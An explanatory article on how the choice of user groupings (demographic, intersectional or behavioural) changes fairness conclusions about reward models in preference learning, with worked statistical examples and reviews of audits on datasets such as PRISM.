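# How the choice of user groupings shapes fairness conclusions in preference learning

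## Preference learning, the people who supply the judgments, and what unfairness means here

Preference learning trains AI models on human judgments of the form "this answer is better than that one". Most chatbots go through it late in their development. A language model that has only learned to predict text is fluent but not especially helpful. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer to a question about grief or a request for a cover letter, but people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers use many thousands of these choices, made by people called annotators, to adjust the model.

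Annotators disagree, and a model that learns from all of them at once may suit some far better than others. Researchers usually look for this unfairness by sorting people into groups and comparing how well the model does for each. They can group people by age or gender, by several such traits at once, by how similar their judgments are, or by how rare their preferences are. The choice of grouping can change the conclusion about whether the model is fair.

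### From comparisons to scores

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in three steps. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of good answers. Second, that model writes pairs of answers to the same prompts, annotators pick the better answer in each pair, and developers train a reward model to score answers so that the picked ones tend to score higher. Third, developers adjust the language model so that it tends to produce high-scoring answers. The resulting model, called the policy, determines which answer a user receives. *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova, 2026) notes that some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, leave the reward model implicit.

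The link between scores and choices is usually a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a one-point lead gives 73%, and a two-point lead gives 88%. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt changes no prediction.

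Training consists of adjusting the reward model's parameters to make a loss as small as possible:

loss = − average of log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

A comparison adds 0.13 to the sum behind that average when the chosen answer leads by two points and 2.13 when it trails by two points, so the formula penalizes confident mistakes heavily. It averages over comparisons and doesn't include who made them.

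### What pooling does to a rare preference

Suppose ten annotators compare a short and a long answer to one prompt. Eight prefer the short answer and two the long one. Write d for the short answer's lead in score. The loss is then

−0.8 log sigmoid(d) − 0.2 log sigmoid(−d),

which is smallest where sigmoid(d) = 0.8, at d = log 4, or about 1.39. The trained model ranks the short answer first for everybody. It is right about eight people and wrong about two, and its overall accuracy of 80% looks respectable. Asking a thousand people would not help if they split the same way. As a forecast about an annotator drawn at random, 80% is exactly right; it fails only as a description of the two people who like long answers.

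Chakraborty and colleagues prove more generally that a single reward model with enough data learns the average of the groups' preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the feedback. They also derive a minimum distance between this shared model and the one that would suit a particular group. That minimum grows as the group's share shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. In their experiment with film reviews, a majority favoured positive sentiment and a minority favoured brevity. The language model they tuned on the single reward wrote very positive text and ignored brevity.

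Common preferences usually win when judgments are pooled, but with more than two answers, a broadly acceptable second choice can beat the majority's favourite. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that standard preference learning combines annotators by the Borda count, a voting rule that gives an answer one point for each rival a voter ranks below it. Suppose six people rank three answers A, B, C in that order, and four rank them B, C, A. Answer A gets 12 points, B gets 14 and C gets 4. If every annotator compares every pair, the reward model ranks B first, although six of the ten people prefer A to B.

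The last step of RLHF can amplify the majority's preference. The policy maximises expected reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the starting model. For one prompt, the solution multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales. If the starting model wrote short and long answers equally often, then at β = 1 the trained policy writes long answers 20% of the time, which matches the share of annotators who prefer them. At β = 0.25, it writes them only 0.4% of the time.

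Personalising the reward model, for instance by adding the user's past choices to its input, is only a partial remedy. Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *PAFO*, find that personalised reward models still predict people with rare preferences less well. They attribute this to the same averaged loss, because common preferences push the parameters more often and more consistently in one direction.

### Three questions under one word

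In this literature "fairness" can mean equal prediction, equal service or equal treatment of text.

Equal prediction means that the reward model predicts each person's choices about equally well. *From Efficiency to Equity* (Gowaikar, Mushkani and colleagues, 2024) contrasts this with the usual standard in classification, where a fair output does not depend on a person's sensitive attributes. In preference learning, the output should depend on the person because people want different things, but the model should capture those preferences with similar accuracy for everyone.

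Equal service concerns how good the policy's answers are for each person. Chakraborty and colleagues measure it with an "alignment gap", the difference in score between the policy that would be best for a group and the policy the group actually gets. Both are scored by the group's own reward, net of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. Accurate prediction does not guarantee equal service. A personalised reward model might predict all ten annotators in the example perfectly, but a policy that must give everyone the same answer would still disappoint either two of them or eight.

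Equal treatment of text concerns the people who wrote the text or appear in it, regardless of their preferences. Song, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All*, took 2,000 paper titles and abstracts from each of eight academic disciplines and tested whether reward models give the abstracts equal scores on average across disciplines. All eight models they tested showed statistically significant differences. These differences are harder to interpret for a model trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, which compares only answers to the same prompt. Adding a constant to the score of every answer about economics would not change the loss, but it would change the average score for economics abstracts.

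In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) used accuracy instead. They used rules to translate a standard test set from White Mainstream English into African American Language. Across 17 reward models, agreement with the preferred answers fell by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was significant for 12 of them. The preferred answers were still those from the original test set, so the experiment shows how the models handle the dialect but not how well they predict what its speakers prefer.

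One formula can serve several of these meanings, which makes the line between them easy to miss. In *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) count a pair as correct when the reward model scores the human-preferred answer higher. They limit the largest difference between any two groups in the average probability the model gives to that answer. The groups may describe the user, such as a student's gender in an educational chatbot, or the content of the prompt, such as whether it asks if Alice or Bob is better at maths. The limit comes close to equal prediction when the groups describe users, but concerns how the model treats text when they describe content.

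Equal prediction and equal service are the subject from here on.

### Measuring accuracy for people and groups

Most of the evidence on equal prediction rests on four quantities:

- User accuracy is the share of one person's comparisons in which the reward model scores the chosen answer above the rejected one.
- Group accuracy is the average user accuracy of the group's members.
- The accuracy gap is the highest group accuracy minus the lowest.
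- Worst-group accuracy is the lowest group accuracy.

In the example with short and long answers, the two camps have group accuracies of 100% and 0%, so the gap is 100 points and worst-group accuracy is zero.

Some researchers compute a group's accuracy over all its members' comparisons together, which gives more weight to members who supplied more comparisons. Suppose a group has two members, one with 90 comparisons predicted at 90% accuracy and one with 10 predicted at 50%. The average accuracy is 70% over people and 86% over comparisons. The accuracy gap between groups should also be reported with worst-group accuracy, because the gap can shrink while every group becomes worse off. If accuracy falls from 90% to 68% for one group and from 70% to 66% for another, the gap shrinks from 20 points to 2.

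A group can have a single member. Gowaikar and colleagues use each user's error, the mean error over users, the error of the worst-served user, and inequality indices such as the Gini coefficient. Estimates for single users are noisy, though. For a user with 20 test comparisons and a true accuracy of 75%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is almost 10 percentage points, so the worst of a hundred such users will look badly served by chance alone.

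Accuracy also covers only the people whose judgments were collected. Stanford's *Whose?*, a textbook chapter on whose preferences such systems learn, uses the example of an AI assistant for scientific reviewers. The reviewers supply all the data, although the results also affect the researchers whose papers are under review. Even for the reviewers, behaviour is an imperfect guide to preference. A postdoc writing at midnight may submit a short review but wish they had written a long one, and a model can predict the short reviews accurately without serving that person well.

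### The datasets

Testing any grouping requires data that links each judgment to the person who made it, or at least to that person's traits. This research repeatedly uses three such datasets of real people's judgments.

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models and rated the answers from 1 to 100. Every rating is linked to a pseudonymous identifier and a detailed profile. Verhoeven and colleagues count 57,900 preference pairs in the dataset. Participants chose their own topics, so a gap between two groups may partly reflect what they talked about.

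DICES contains safety ratings of chatbot conversations but no pairwise preferences. For *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States rate the same 350 conversations, and kept the ratings from 104 of those people after quality checks. In a larger set, 173 people in the United States and India each rated some of 990 conversations. The data include each rater's identifier, gender, age and race or ethnicity. Because everyone in the smaller set rated every conversation, differences between its groups cannot come from rating different conversations.

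OpinionQA contains survey answers to 1,498 multiple-choice questions from 15 Pew Research Center polls. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) used it to compare language models' answers with those of 60 demographic groups in the United States. The dataset records what people think about topics such as guns or privacy, not which chatbot answer they would pick.

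Verhoeven and colleagues also studied Community, a dataset of real people's judgments whose balanced English portion has about 770 people and 137,000 pairs. Their reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from the participants with the least education. Almost all of those participants had joined in a separate recruitment wave, so the gap may be due to how people were recruited rather than to their schooling.

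The other two datasets, Personal-LLM and DSP, have simulated users. *PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) collected 10,402 prompts with eight answers each and used ten existing reward models to score every answer. A simulated user is a set of weights on those ten scores. Zollo and colleagues do not claim that these users closely resemble real people. Zhao and colleagues built 100 simulated users for fairness tests, each with 20 training and 20 test comparisons between that user's favourite and least favourite answers. They drew the weights so unevenly that most of these users probably each closely match one of the ten reward models.

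DSP (domain-specific preferences) involved no human annotators either. In *Everyone Deserves A Reward*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer 13,000 queries as a practitioner in academia, business, entertainment, or literature and art, and treated each answer as the one its field would prefer. That produced 52,000 comparisons. Zhao and colleagues used this data to simulate 500 users of five types: 60% prefer the academic style, 25% the business style, and 5% each the entertainment, literary and plain styles. Such data is useful because the true groups are known exactly, but real preferences may not fall into types at all.

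Many widely used preference datasets don't allow this kind of test. Gowaikar and colleagues list Safe RLHF, Helpful and Harmless, WebGPT, ImageReward and AVA as datasets without user identifiers, and Mire and colleagues note that outsiders can learn little about who annotated most reward datasets. Researchers can use such data to report overall accuracy or compare kinds of text, but without annotator identifiers or traits they can't group annotators by gender, similarity or rarity. They therefore can't distinguish a model that always fails the same fifth of annotators from one that spreads its errors evenly.

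## Why the same model can look fair or unfair under different groupings

A reward model can be equally accurate for young and old people, and across two regions, yet be inaccurate for some combinations of age and region. An invented example with round numbers shows how this happens, and how grouping the same people by their behaviour changes the conclusion about fairness again.

### One model, several verdicts

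In a hypothetical set of 400 users, there are 100 in each combination of age (young or old) and region (north or south). The model's accuracy averages 90% for young northerners and old southerners, and 60% for young southerners and old northerners. It therefore averages 75% for young people, old people, northerners and southerners alike. The accuracy gap is zero when users are grouped by age or region alone, but 30 points when they are grouped by both.

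*Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel et al., 2018) gives a starker example, in which a classifier returns a positive result only for black men and white women. In a population split evenly by race and gender, it accepts half of each race and half of each gender, but no black women. The differences cancel this exactly only when the subgroups are the same size. With 150 young northerners instead of 100, the earlier example would have 3-point gaps by age and by region, which would still look harmless next to the 30-point gap between subgroups.

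Now suppose every cell contains both mainstream users, who have common preferences, and dissenters, who have different ones. The model correctly predicts 95% of mainstream users' choices but only 45% of dissenters' choices.

| Cell | Mainstream users | Dissenters | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young, north | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Old, south | 90 | 10 | 90% |
| Young, south | 30 | 70 | 60% |
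| Old, north | 30 | 70 | 60% |

Grouping by behaviour gives groups of 240 and 160 people, with a 50-point gap in accuracy between them. The model's predictions and its overall accuracy of 75% are unchanged. A fairness rule tied to one attribute doesn't detect gaps that appear only under other groupings, so this model could satisfy the limit that Choi and colleagues place on differences between groups if the chosen attribute were age or region.

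A developer who checks age and region separately would fix nothing, while one who checks the combinations would try to help young southerners and old northerners, perhaps by collecting more comparisons from them or giving their comparisons more weight. This would reach 140 of the 160 dissenters but miss the 20 in the other two cells, and it would include 60 mainstream users whom the model already serves well. Counting everyone in the two badly served cells twice would raise the dissenters' share of the training data from 40% to 50%, whereas counting each of the 160 dissenters twice would raise it to 57%.

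Grouping by behaviour would reach all 160, if the developer knew who they were. In practice an algorithm has to infer who belongs in each group from people's judgments, and it makes mistakes. If it put a fifth of each type in the wrong group, the gap would fall from 50 points to 29. Behavioural groups also hide that dissenters are seven times as common among young southerners as among young northerners, which might be the best clue to what went wrong. The survey *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the same trade-off between demographic categories, which are easy to interpret and useful for audits but can be weak proxies for preferences, and clusters, which may predict behaviour better but are harder to interpret and govern. It suggests combining the two by keeping the social categories for audits and learning how preferences vary within each one.

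### How much of the inequality each grouping captures

The accuracy gap looks only at the best-served and worst-served groups. Variance takes everyone into account, and the law of total variance splits it exactly for any partition:

variance between users = variance between group averages + average variance within groups,

with each group weighted by its size. In the example, 60% of users are 20 points above the mean and 40% are 30 points below it, so the variance between users is 0.6 × 20² + 0.4 × 30² = 600 squared percentage points.

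Both age groups average 75% accuracy, so grouping by age captures none of the variance of 600, and neither does grouping by region. Each of the four combinations of age and region lies 15 points from the mean, so grouping by both captures 15² = 225. The other 375 comes from differences between mainstream users and dissenters within those four groups. Grouping by behaviour captures all 600, but only because the example gives every user of the same type the same accuracy.

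Speicher, Heidari and colleagues (2018), in *A Unified Approach to Quantifying Algorithmic Unfairness*, apply this kind of split to inequality indices from economics. Their experiments use half the squared coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean), which gives the same shares as variance: 0% for age, 37.5% for the combination and 100% for behaviour. They also show that a developer should look at both parts, because a model chosen only to minimise inequality between groups can have more inequality within them, and more overall, than a model chosen to minimise the total at the same required accuracy. In their tests on income and criminal-risk data, some fairness methods removed the differences between groups but left overall inequality higher than ordinary training did.

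The gap and the variance can also support different conclusions because only the variance depends on group size. If four of the 400 users had an accuracy of 45% and everyone else had 75%, the gap would again be 30 points, but the variance between the two groups would be about 9, compared with 225 for the four cells.

The same calculation works for the simulated PersonalLLM users of Zhao and colleagues. A standard reward model predicted 57% of comparisons correctly for users with rare preferences and 88% for the rest. The published averages imply that 15 of the 100 users were in the minority, and that the difference between the two groups accounts for about 124 of the total variance of 256 in accuracy across users. With 20 test comparisons per user, chance accounts for roughly another 60. That leaves about 70 for real differences within the groups, which is more than a third of the real inequality,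 even though the groups were designed around how rare users' preferences were.

### Why finer groups never shrink the true gap

A refinement of a partition splits some or all of its groups into smaller ones. The four cells in the example refine both the grouping by age and the grouping by region.

Suppose a group of n people consists of subgroups with n₁, n₂, … members and accuracies a₁, a₂, …. The group's accuracy is their weighted average,

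a = (n₁/n)a₁ + (n₂/n)a₂ + …,

and an average can't lie above its largest term or below its smallest. So the best-served group contains a subgroup at least as accurate as itself, and the worst-served group contains one no more accurate than itself. The difference between those two subgroups is at least the old gap, and the new gap is at least that difference. Refinement can therefore widen the true gap or leave it unchanged, but never shrink it. By the same argument, worst-group accuracy can only fall or stay the same.

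Speicher and colleagues prove the matching result for the between-group part of inequality when two partitions are crossed. If the groups are split until each contains only one user, the gap becomes the difference between the best-served and worst-served users, which is 50 points in the example. Gowaikar and colleagues call this the maximal error gap.

The proof applies only to nested groupings. Grouping by behaviour does not subdivide the age and region groups, so its larger gap is specific to this example. The error-prone version above had a slightly smaller gap than the four cells. The proof also requires a measure that averages over people. It fails for AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, because the AUROC for a large group includes pairs of cases from different subgroups.

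One practical consequence is that a developer can make a reported gap smaller without touching the model, simply by merging groups.

### Why noise widens the measured gap

Splitting users into more groups also tends to widen the measured gap when there is no true gap, because each group's estimate is noisier and at least one group is more likely to get an extreme estimate by chance. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 75% for everyone, and a developer tests it on 3,200 comparisons with independent errors, divided equally among the groups. A group with n comparisons has a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25/n). The expected gap between the highest and lowest group is about 1.1 standard errors for two groups, 2.8 for eight and 4.1 for 32, which is about 1, 6 and 18 percentage points respectively.

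| Groups | Comparisons per group | Standard error | Expected gap, everyone at 75% | Expected gap, the 400 users assigned by lottery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,600 | 1.1 points | 1 point | 2 points |
| 8 | 400 | 2.2 points | 6 points | 11 points |
| 32 | 100 | 4.3 points | 18 points | 32 points |

The last column uses the mainstream users and dissenters from the example, with eight comparisons each, and assigns them to groups at random. The gaps are wider because errors are no longer independent. If the model gets one of a dissenter's comparisons wrong, it tends to get the others wrong too. With 32 groups, random assignment produces a gap as large as the real one between the four cells. With four groups of 100 people, it would produce a gap of about 6 points, so a measured gap of 30 points would be hard to attribute to chance.

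In *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022) simulated 5,000 people split equally into 5 to 150 groups. All six summary measures they tried, including the gap, exaggerated the true disparities, and the exaggeration grew with the number of groups. A model could therefore seem less fair across 40 languages than across 15 age bands even if the true disparities were the same.

Lum and colleagues give a simple correction for variance. The expected variance between measured group accuracies is the true variance plus the average squared standard error, so an analyst can subtract the second term. With 32 groups in the table, noise alone contributes about 19 squared points. They also tested an income classifier on census data. Its success at identifying high earners seemed to vary significantly by race and by age, but after a correction they could not rule out that there was no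 variation.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) compares reward models' accuracy across groups of people mentioned in test questions, not groups of users. One model chose the right answer in 33% of questions about Asian nationality and 62.5% of those about people with cerebral palsy. The differences across 48 such categories were statistically significant, with a chi-squared statistic of 81.9. Chance alone would produce about 47 on average, so more than half of the measured variation could be noise.

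Uneven numbers of annotators can distort even a comparison of two groups. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) studies how closely language models match the ratings of different demographic groups, some of which had five annotators for an item while others had only one. Keeping one random annotation per group for each item substantially shrank the gaps between groups, and a few gaps reversed for base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. For instruction-tuned models, the gaps by race shrank but kept their direction in every model.

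### How to compare gaps across groupings

A gap of 18 points across 32 groups and one of 6 points across eight may both be due to chance. The simplest check is to shuffle people at random among groups of the same sizes many times, recompute the gap each time, and see whether the real gap is unusually large by comparison. Each person's comparisons have to stay together in the shuffle, because their errors are clustered and shuffling comparisons individually would underestimate the gaps that chance can produce.

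Confidence intervals need care for the same reason. They are often computed with the bootstrap, which draws many new samples from the original sample, but each redraw adds a second layer of noise to the noise already in the original. In a simulation by Lum and colleagues with 100 equally well-served groups, ordinary 95% bootstrap intervals for the variance across groups never contained the true value of zero. Intervals corrected for both layers of noise contained it more than 99% of the time.

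The number of groups matters too. If an auditor computes a separate 95% interval for each of 32 groups, the chance that at least one misses the true value is about 81%. The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error rate by the number of groups, which would widen each interval in the table's last row from ±8.5 points to ±13.7. Such corrections can change the conclusion. *Whose View of Safety?* (2025) compares how much people agree within and across groups when they rate the safety of AI-generated images. Among six combinations of gender and age, one result was significant before correction and none was afterwards.

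Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, distinguish certifying that a model is adequate for every group from flagging groups for further investigation. Certification requires bounds that hold for all groups at once, which they obtain by bootstrapping the largest error over the whole collection of groups, scaled for group size. Flagging can tolerate some false alarms. In data on COMPAS, an algorithm that predicts reoffending, they examined 58 groups defined by race, gender and age. They flagged groups whose false positive rate was more than 5 percentage points above average, using a method that holds the expected share of flags that are wrong to 10%.

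Wide intervals for small groups are not evidence of fairness. A developer who declares a model fair whenever the interval includes zero has a reason to collect as little data as possible. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) proposes measures, based on hypothesis tests, that reward developers for collecting more data. Partial pooling, which uses information from related groups, can also make estimates for small groups more stable.

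Another problem with behavioural groupings is that the data used to define the groups may also be used to test the model. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of everyone it misclassifies. Suppose again that true accuracy is 75% for everybody and each user has eight test comparisons. Sorting users into a better-served and a worse-served half by their measured accuracy would give a gap of about 23 points between the halves, but the expected gap on fresh comparisons would be zero. Clusters built from the judgments that later test the model carry a milder version of this risk, as do algorithms that search many subgroups for the worst-served one.

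To fix this, a developer can define the groups with one set of comparisons and measure accuracy with another. To check whether the grouping also works for people whose comparisons didn't help define it, the developer needs new people. The developer can assign them to groups using some of their comparisons and test the model on the rest.

### Models scored under more than one grouping

The best evidence on coarse and fine categories comes from medicine. Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues used data from 418,000 visits to a Boston emergency department to test models that predict outcomes such as hospital admission (*Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, 2023). They compared four broad race groups with 26 narrower ones. In 9 of 12 combinations of outcome and performance measure, performance varied more among the narrow groups within a broad group than between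 the broad groups. Within the White group, for example, the models did worse for Brazilian patients on all three outcomes.

Noise could explain this result, since the narrow groups are smaller. To test this, Movva and colleagues cut the broad groups down to a similar average size, and the same 9 combinations still showed more variation inside the broad groups. Some of that variation reflects how common each outcome is in a group, which affects several of their measures even when a model ranks patients equally well. Something similar may happen with preference data, where a group that often has to choose between two nearly equal answers will be harder to predict.

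Training on the finest group labels does not always produce the fairest model. Wang, Ramaswamy and Russakovsky (2022), in *Towards Intersectionality in Machine Learning*, trained fairness algorithms on US census data with Asian and Pacific Islander people labelled as one group, two groups or more than ten, and always tested them on the finest groups. When the task was to predict long commutes, training with two groups gave the smallest gap between the groups tested. Wang et al. recommend evaluating at the finest level possible, with error bars, and choosing the training categories by experiment.

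*Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (2026) offers a closer parallel to the contrast between demographic and behavioural groupings. It tests a model that looks for enlarged hearts in medical images. Accuracy ranged from 61% to 92% across subgroups discovered by an algorithm, and the disparities were larger than for groups based on recorded metadata. In 8 of 17 discovered subgroups, accuracy differed significantly from accuracy on the remaining images. However, the share of images with an enlarged heart also varied, from 8% to 61%, which may explain part of the spread in accuracy.

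Recommender systems, which learn people's tastes from their behaviour, are closer to preference learning. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) evaluated eight runs on three datasets and found that recommendations can be highly fair to groups but very unfair to individuals. Two groups can receive recommendations of similar average quality while quality varies widely within each group, as in the two age groups in the 400-user example.

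No published study seems to score one reward model on the same people under both demographic and behavioural groupings. Zhao and colleagues report how accuracy varies with the rarity of a preference and across individual users, but their simulated users have no demographic traits. The PRISM dataset would allow the comparison because it includes participant identifiers and profiles, but the results would still be noisy. If PRISM's participants varied as much as the 400 users in the example, randomly assigning them to 32 equal groups would produce a gap of about 15 points, even with every preference pair available for testing.

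## Grouping people by demographic category

Demographic audits group people by traits such as age, gender, religion and ethnicity. They are easy to run and explain because an auditor needs only a questionnaire and the annotators' comparisons. They can show that a reward model predicts one group's preferences less accurately than another's on average, but they show much less about any individual in the group.

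### How an audit works

Annotators usually report these attributes themselves. PRISM participants, for example, filled in a survey about their age, gender, employment, education, marital status, English proficiency, religion, ethnicity and location. An auditor can't easily verify such answers, but asking is more reliable than guessing someone's ethnicity from a name. People who decline to answer, as 79 of about 1,400 PRISM participants did for ethnicity, drop out of the comparison.

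The auditor then has to decide which categories to keep, merge or drop. *Whose Preferences?* (Agis Lerner, Ash and colleagues, 2024) leaves non-binary annotators out of comparisons by gender because there were so few, and reduces race to white and non-white, and age to under 38 and 38 or over. *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2025) keeps ten religious groups, one of which had three members. Merging makes estimates more stable but can hide gaps between the merged groups.

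Finally, the auditor tests whether the groups differ by more than chance. A chi-squared test compares the counts in each group with those expected if all groups were alike. Logistic regression estimates the effect of one attribute while holding the others fixed, which can help explain a gap but can also make it seem to disappear. Suppose a model predicts retired people's preferences badly, and therefore old people's too, since most old people are retired. A regression that includes retirement may find no effect of age, even though the model still serves old people worse.

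### Groups that disagree about fairness

Agis Lerner and colleagues looked for disagreement among annotators before examining models. They paid 1,000 crowdworkers to judge pairs of similar, often toxic comments that mentioned different people, such as members of two religions. Earlier annotators had disagreed about all 1,500 pairs. Each crowdworker saw 20 pairs, judged whether it would be unfair for a moderator to delete one comment but not the other, and guessed how the average American would answer.

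The table gives the odds that a group would accept unequal treatment of the two comments, relative to a comparison group. An asterisk marks differences significant at the 5% level after correction for multiple tests.

| Group and comparison group | Own opinion | Guess about the average American |
|---|---|---|
| 38 or over / under 38 | 0.85* | 1.27* |
| White / non-white | 0.94 | 0.91* |
| Independent / Democrat | 0.81* | 0.68* |
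| Republican / Democrat | 1.10 | 1.13* |
| High school / bachelor's degree | 0.79* | 0.72* |
| LGBTQ+ / not LGBTQ+ | 0.94 | 1.25* |

These differences are modest. If half of the graduates accepted unequal treatment, an odds ratio of 0.79 would mean that about 44% of people with only a high school education did. Men and women did not differ significantly on either question. The odds ratios show that older annotators were less willing to accept unequal treatment themselves but more likely to expect the average American to accept it, although the paper's text reports the opposite.

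Demographic groups sometimes differ even less than this. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, mostly in the United States and the United Kingdom, chose the better of two actions in everyday scenarios. Their tendency to choose actions that showed a given trait was similar across all recorded demographic groups.

Agis Lerner and colleagues next trained classifiers on one group's answers at a time, using the guesses about the average American because most of their earlier data contained nothing else. Training on a group's own answers did not reliably improve predictions for that group. For annotators aged 38 or over, the classifier trained on younger annotators reached a balanced accuracy of 62.9%, while the one trained on their own age group reached 59.1%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies for the two possible answers, so random guessing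 gives 50%.

They then combined the group classifiers by vote, giving each group equal weight, and compared this ensemble with a single classifier trained on everyone's answers. The ensemble did significantly better for eight of nine broad groups. Balanced accuracy rose from 56.5% to 60.5% for non-white annotators and from 63.0% to 68.4% for white annotators, so the gap between them grew from 6.5 to 7.9 percentage points.

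The improvement may come from combining several classifiers' votes rather than from weighting groups equally. Such votes often beat a single classifier however the training data are grouped, and the gains for both large and small groups fit that explanation. An ensemble trained on randomly assigned groups of the same sizes would be a better comparison.

### Gaps in nine reward models

Li and colleagues tested nine publicly available reward models, with 2 to 27 billion parameters, on PRISM. For each group, they measured how often the model and the participant preferred the same answer across all of the group's comparisons. Their "agreement disparity" is the accuracy gap defined earlier, except that it weights each comparison equally rather than each person.

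Across nine models and nine attributes, 58 of the 81 chi-squared tests gave a p-value below 0.05, whereas chance would produce about four. The table shows six of the attributes.

| Attribute | People in smallest group | Accuracy gap across models | Models with a significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Religion | 3 | 7.8 to 16.1 points | 8 of 9 |
| Ethnicity | 8 | 3.5 to 8.4 points | 9 of 9 |
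| Location | 43 | 2.7 to 8.1 points | 8 of 9 |
| Age | 95 | 1.0 to 5.4 points | 8 of 9 |
| Education | 3 | 2.5 to 6.0 points | 2 of 9 |
| Gender | 20 | 0.8 to 5.6 points | 4 of 9 |

Religion has the largest gaps, but also some of the smallest groups: three Sikhs, five Hindus and six followers of folk religions. PRISM has about 41 comparisons per participant. If a model agreed with everybody 65% of the time and all comparisons were independent, noise alone would produce an average gap of about 7 points across the ten religious groups. The same calculation gives only about 2 points across the nine locations, and eight of the nine models had location gaps of more than 5 points. The evidence for unequal accuracy is therefore stronger for location than for religion.

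The p-values probably overstate the evidence for every attribute. A standard chi-squared test treats all comparisons as independent, although each participant's errors are clustered.

A reward model can also predict two groups equally well even if they want different things. Li and colleagues found highly significant gender differences in how much participants said they cared about safety (p ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹⁶), yet only four of the nine reward models showed a significant difference in agreement by gender. Unequal accuracy can also arise simply because one group's choices are less consistent.

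To reduce the gaps, Li and colleagues developed a method called FaRM. They asked language models such as GPT-4o to answer controversial questions as a member of each demographic group. They then fine-tuned two reward models to give paired answers from different groups similar scores, by minimising

(1 − λ) × average of (r(a₁) − r(a₂))² + λ × ‖θ − θ₀‖².

Here a₁ and a₂ are the paired answers, r is the reward, θ is the model's parameters, and θ₀ is their original values. The second term keeps θ close to θ₀. Without it, a reward model could optimize the formula by giving every answer the same score, which would make it useless in practice.

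The average accuracy gap across the nine attributes fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points in the smaller model and from 5.5 to 3.1 in the larger one. Average scores on four standard tests of reward-model quality also fell, by 4.6 points in the smaller model and 8.6 in the larger one. Li and colleagues report that agreement improved for some badly served groups and fell slightly for some well-served ones, but their main results give only the gap, not worst-group accuracy. A language model generated the training answers by imitating members of each group, such as Buddhists or retired people. Real members of those groups may not want the reward model to treat such answers as equally good.

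### Whether different models favour the same groups

*Reward Model Perspectives* tests whether the same groups come out ahead under different reward models. It turns each model's scores into survey answers. For every OpinionQA question, each answer option gets a share proportional to e^r, where r is the model's score for that option. The study then compares these shares with the answers of 60 demographic groups, using

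alignment = average over questions of 1 − W / (N − 1),

where N is the number of options. W is the Wasserstein distance, the average number of steps along the answer scale needed to turn one set of answers into the other. Suppose a question has four ordered options, everyone in a group picks the second, and the model splits its shares equally between the first and second. Half of the model's share has to move one step, so W is 0.5 and alignment on that question is 0.83.

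Overall alignment with people depended mainly on which reward model was used. On PRISM, where the study uses a different distance measure, alignment with all respondents together ranged from 0.73 to 0.93 across seven reward models. Some of this variation may come from the scale of the models' scores. Multiplying a model's scores by five doesn't change how it ranks answers, but it turns a 73–27 split between two options into 99–1.

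The order of the groups was more consistent across models. On OpinionQA, the average rank correlation between models was 0.67, where 1 means the order is identical. It was 0.91 for income groups, 0.83 for political parties and 0.80 for age groups, but 0.42 for education, 0.30 for ethnicity and 0.05 for citizenship. The models best matched people from the American South and people with less formal education.

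Together with Li and colleagues' results, the low correlation for ethnicity suggests that ethnic groups may fare differently under almost every reward model, but that the group that does worst may vary between models. An audit of one model would then be a poor guide to another. However, the two studies used different measures and mostly different models.

*Reward Model Perspectives* tested whether prompts could make reward models better match a target demographic group. The prompts added a short description of a group member, an instruction to answer as one, or a survey question that revealed the demographic attribute. The effects were small, and most models matched the target group better without such a prompt. Most of the experiments date from the third quarter of 2024, so newer reward models may respond differently.

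### What counts as a demographic group

Song and colleagues had reward models score abstracts of papers from eight academic disciplines. They describe the disciplines as demographic groups because physicists, or economists, share an occupation, but they didn't survey any physicists or economists. A model's score for a physics abstract is weak evidence of how well it predicts which answers physicists prefer, especially when they ask about something other than physics, such as a rental contract. An audit by occupation would need judgments from people in each occupation.

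Another problem is that their main measure depends on the zero point of a reward model's scores, which is often arbitrary. The measure divides the largest difference between two disciplines' average scores by the average across all disciplines. With two disciplines that average 1 and 2, it is 67%. Adding 10 to every score reduces it to 9% without changing any ranking.

By this measure, the top two models on RewardBench, a reward model leaderboard, looked fairest, at 10% and 12%. But one of them, Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, had the second-largest F-statistic of the eight models. That statistic compares differences between disciplines with variation within each discipline, and does not depend on the zero point. These results are therefore weak evidence that better reward models are fairer.

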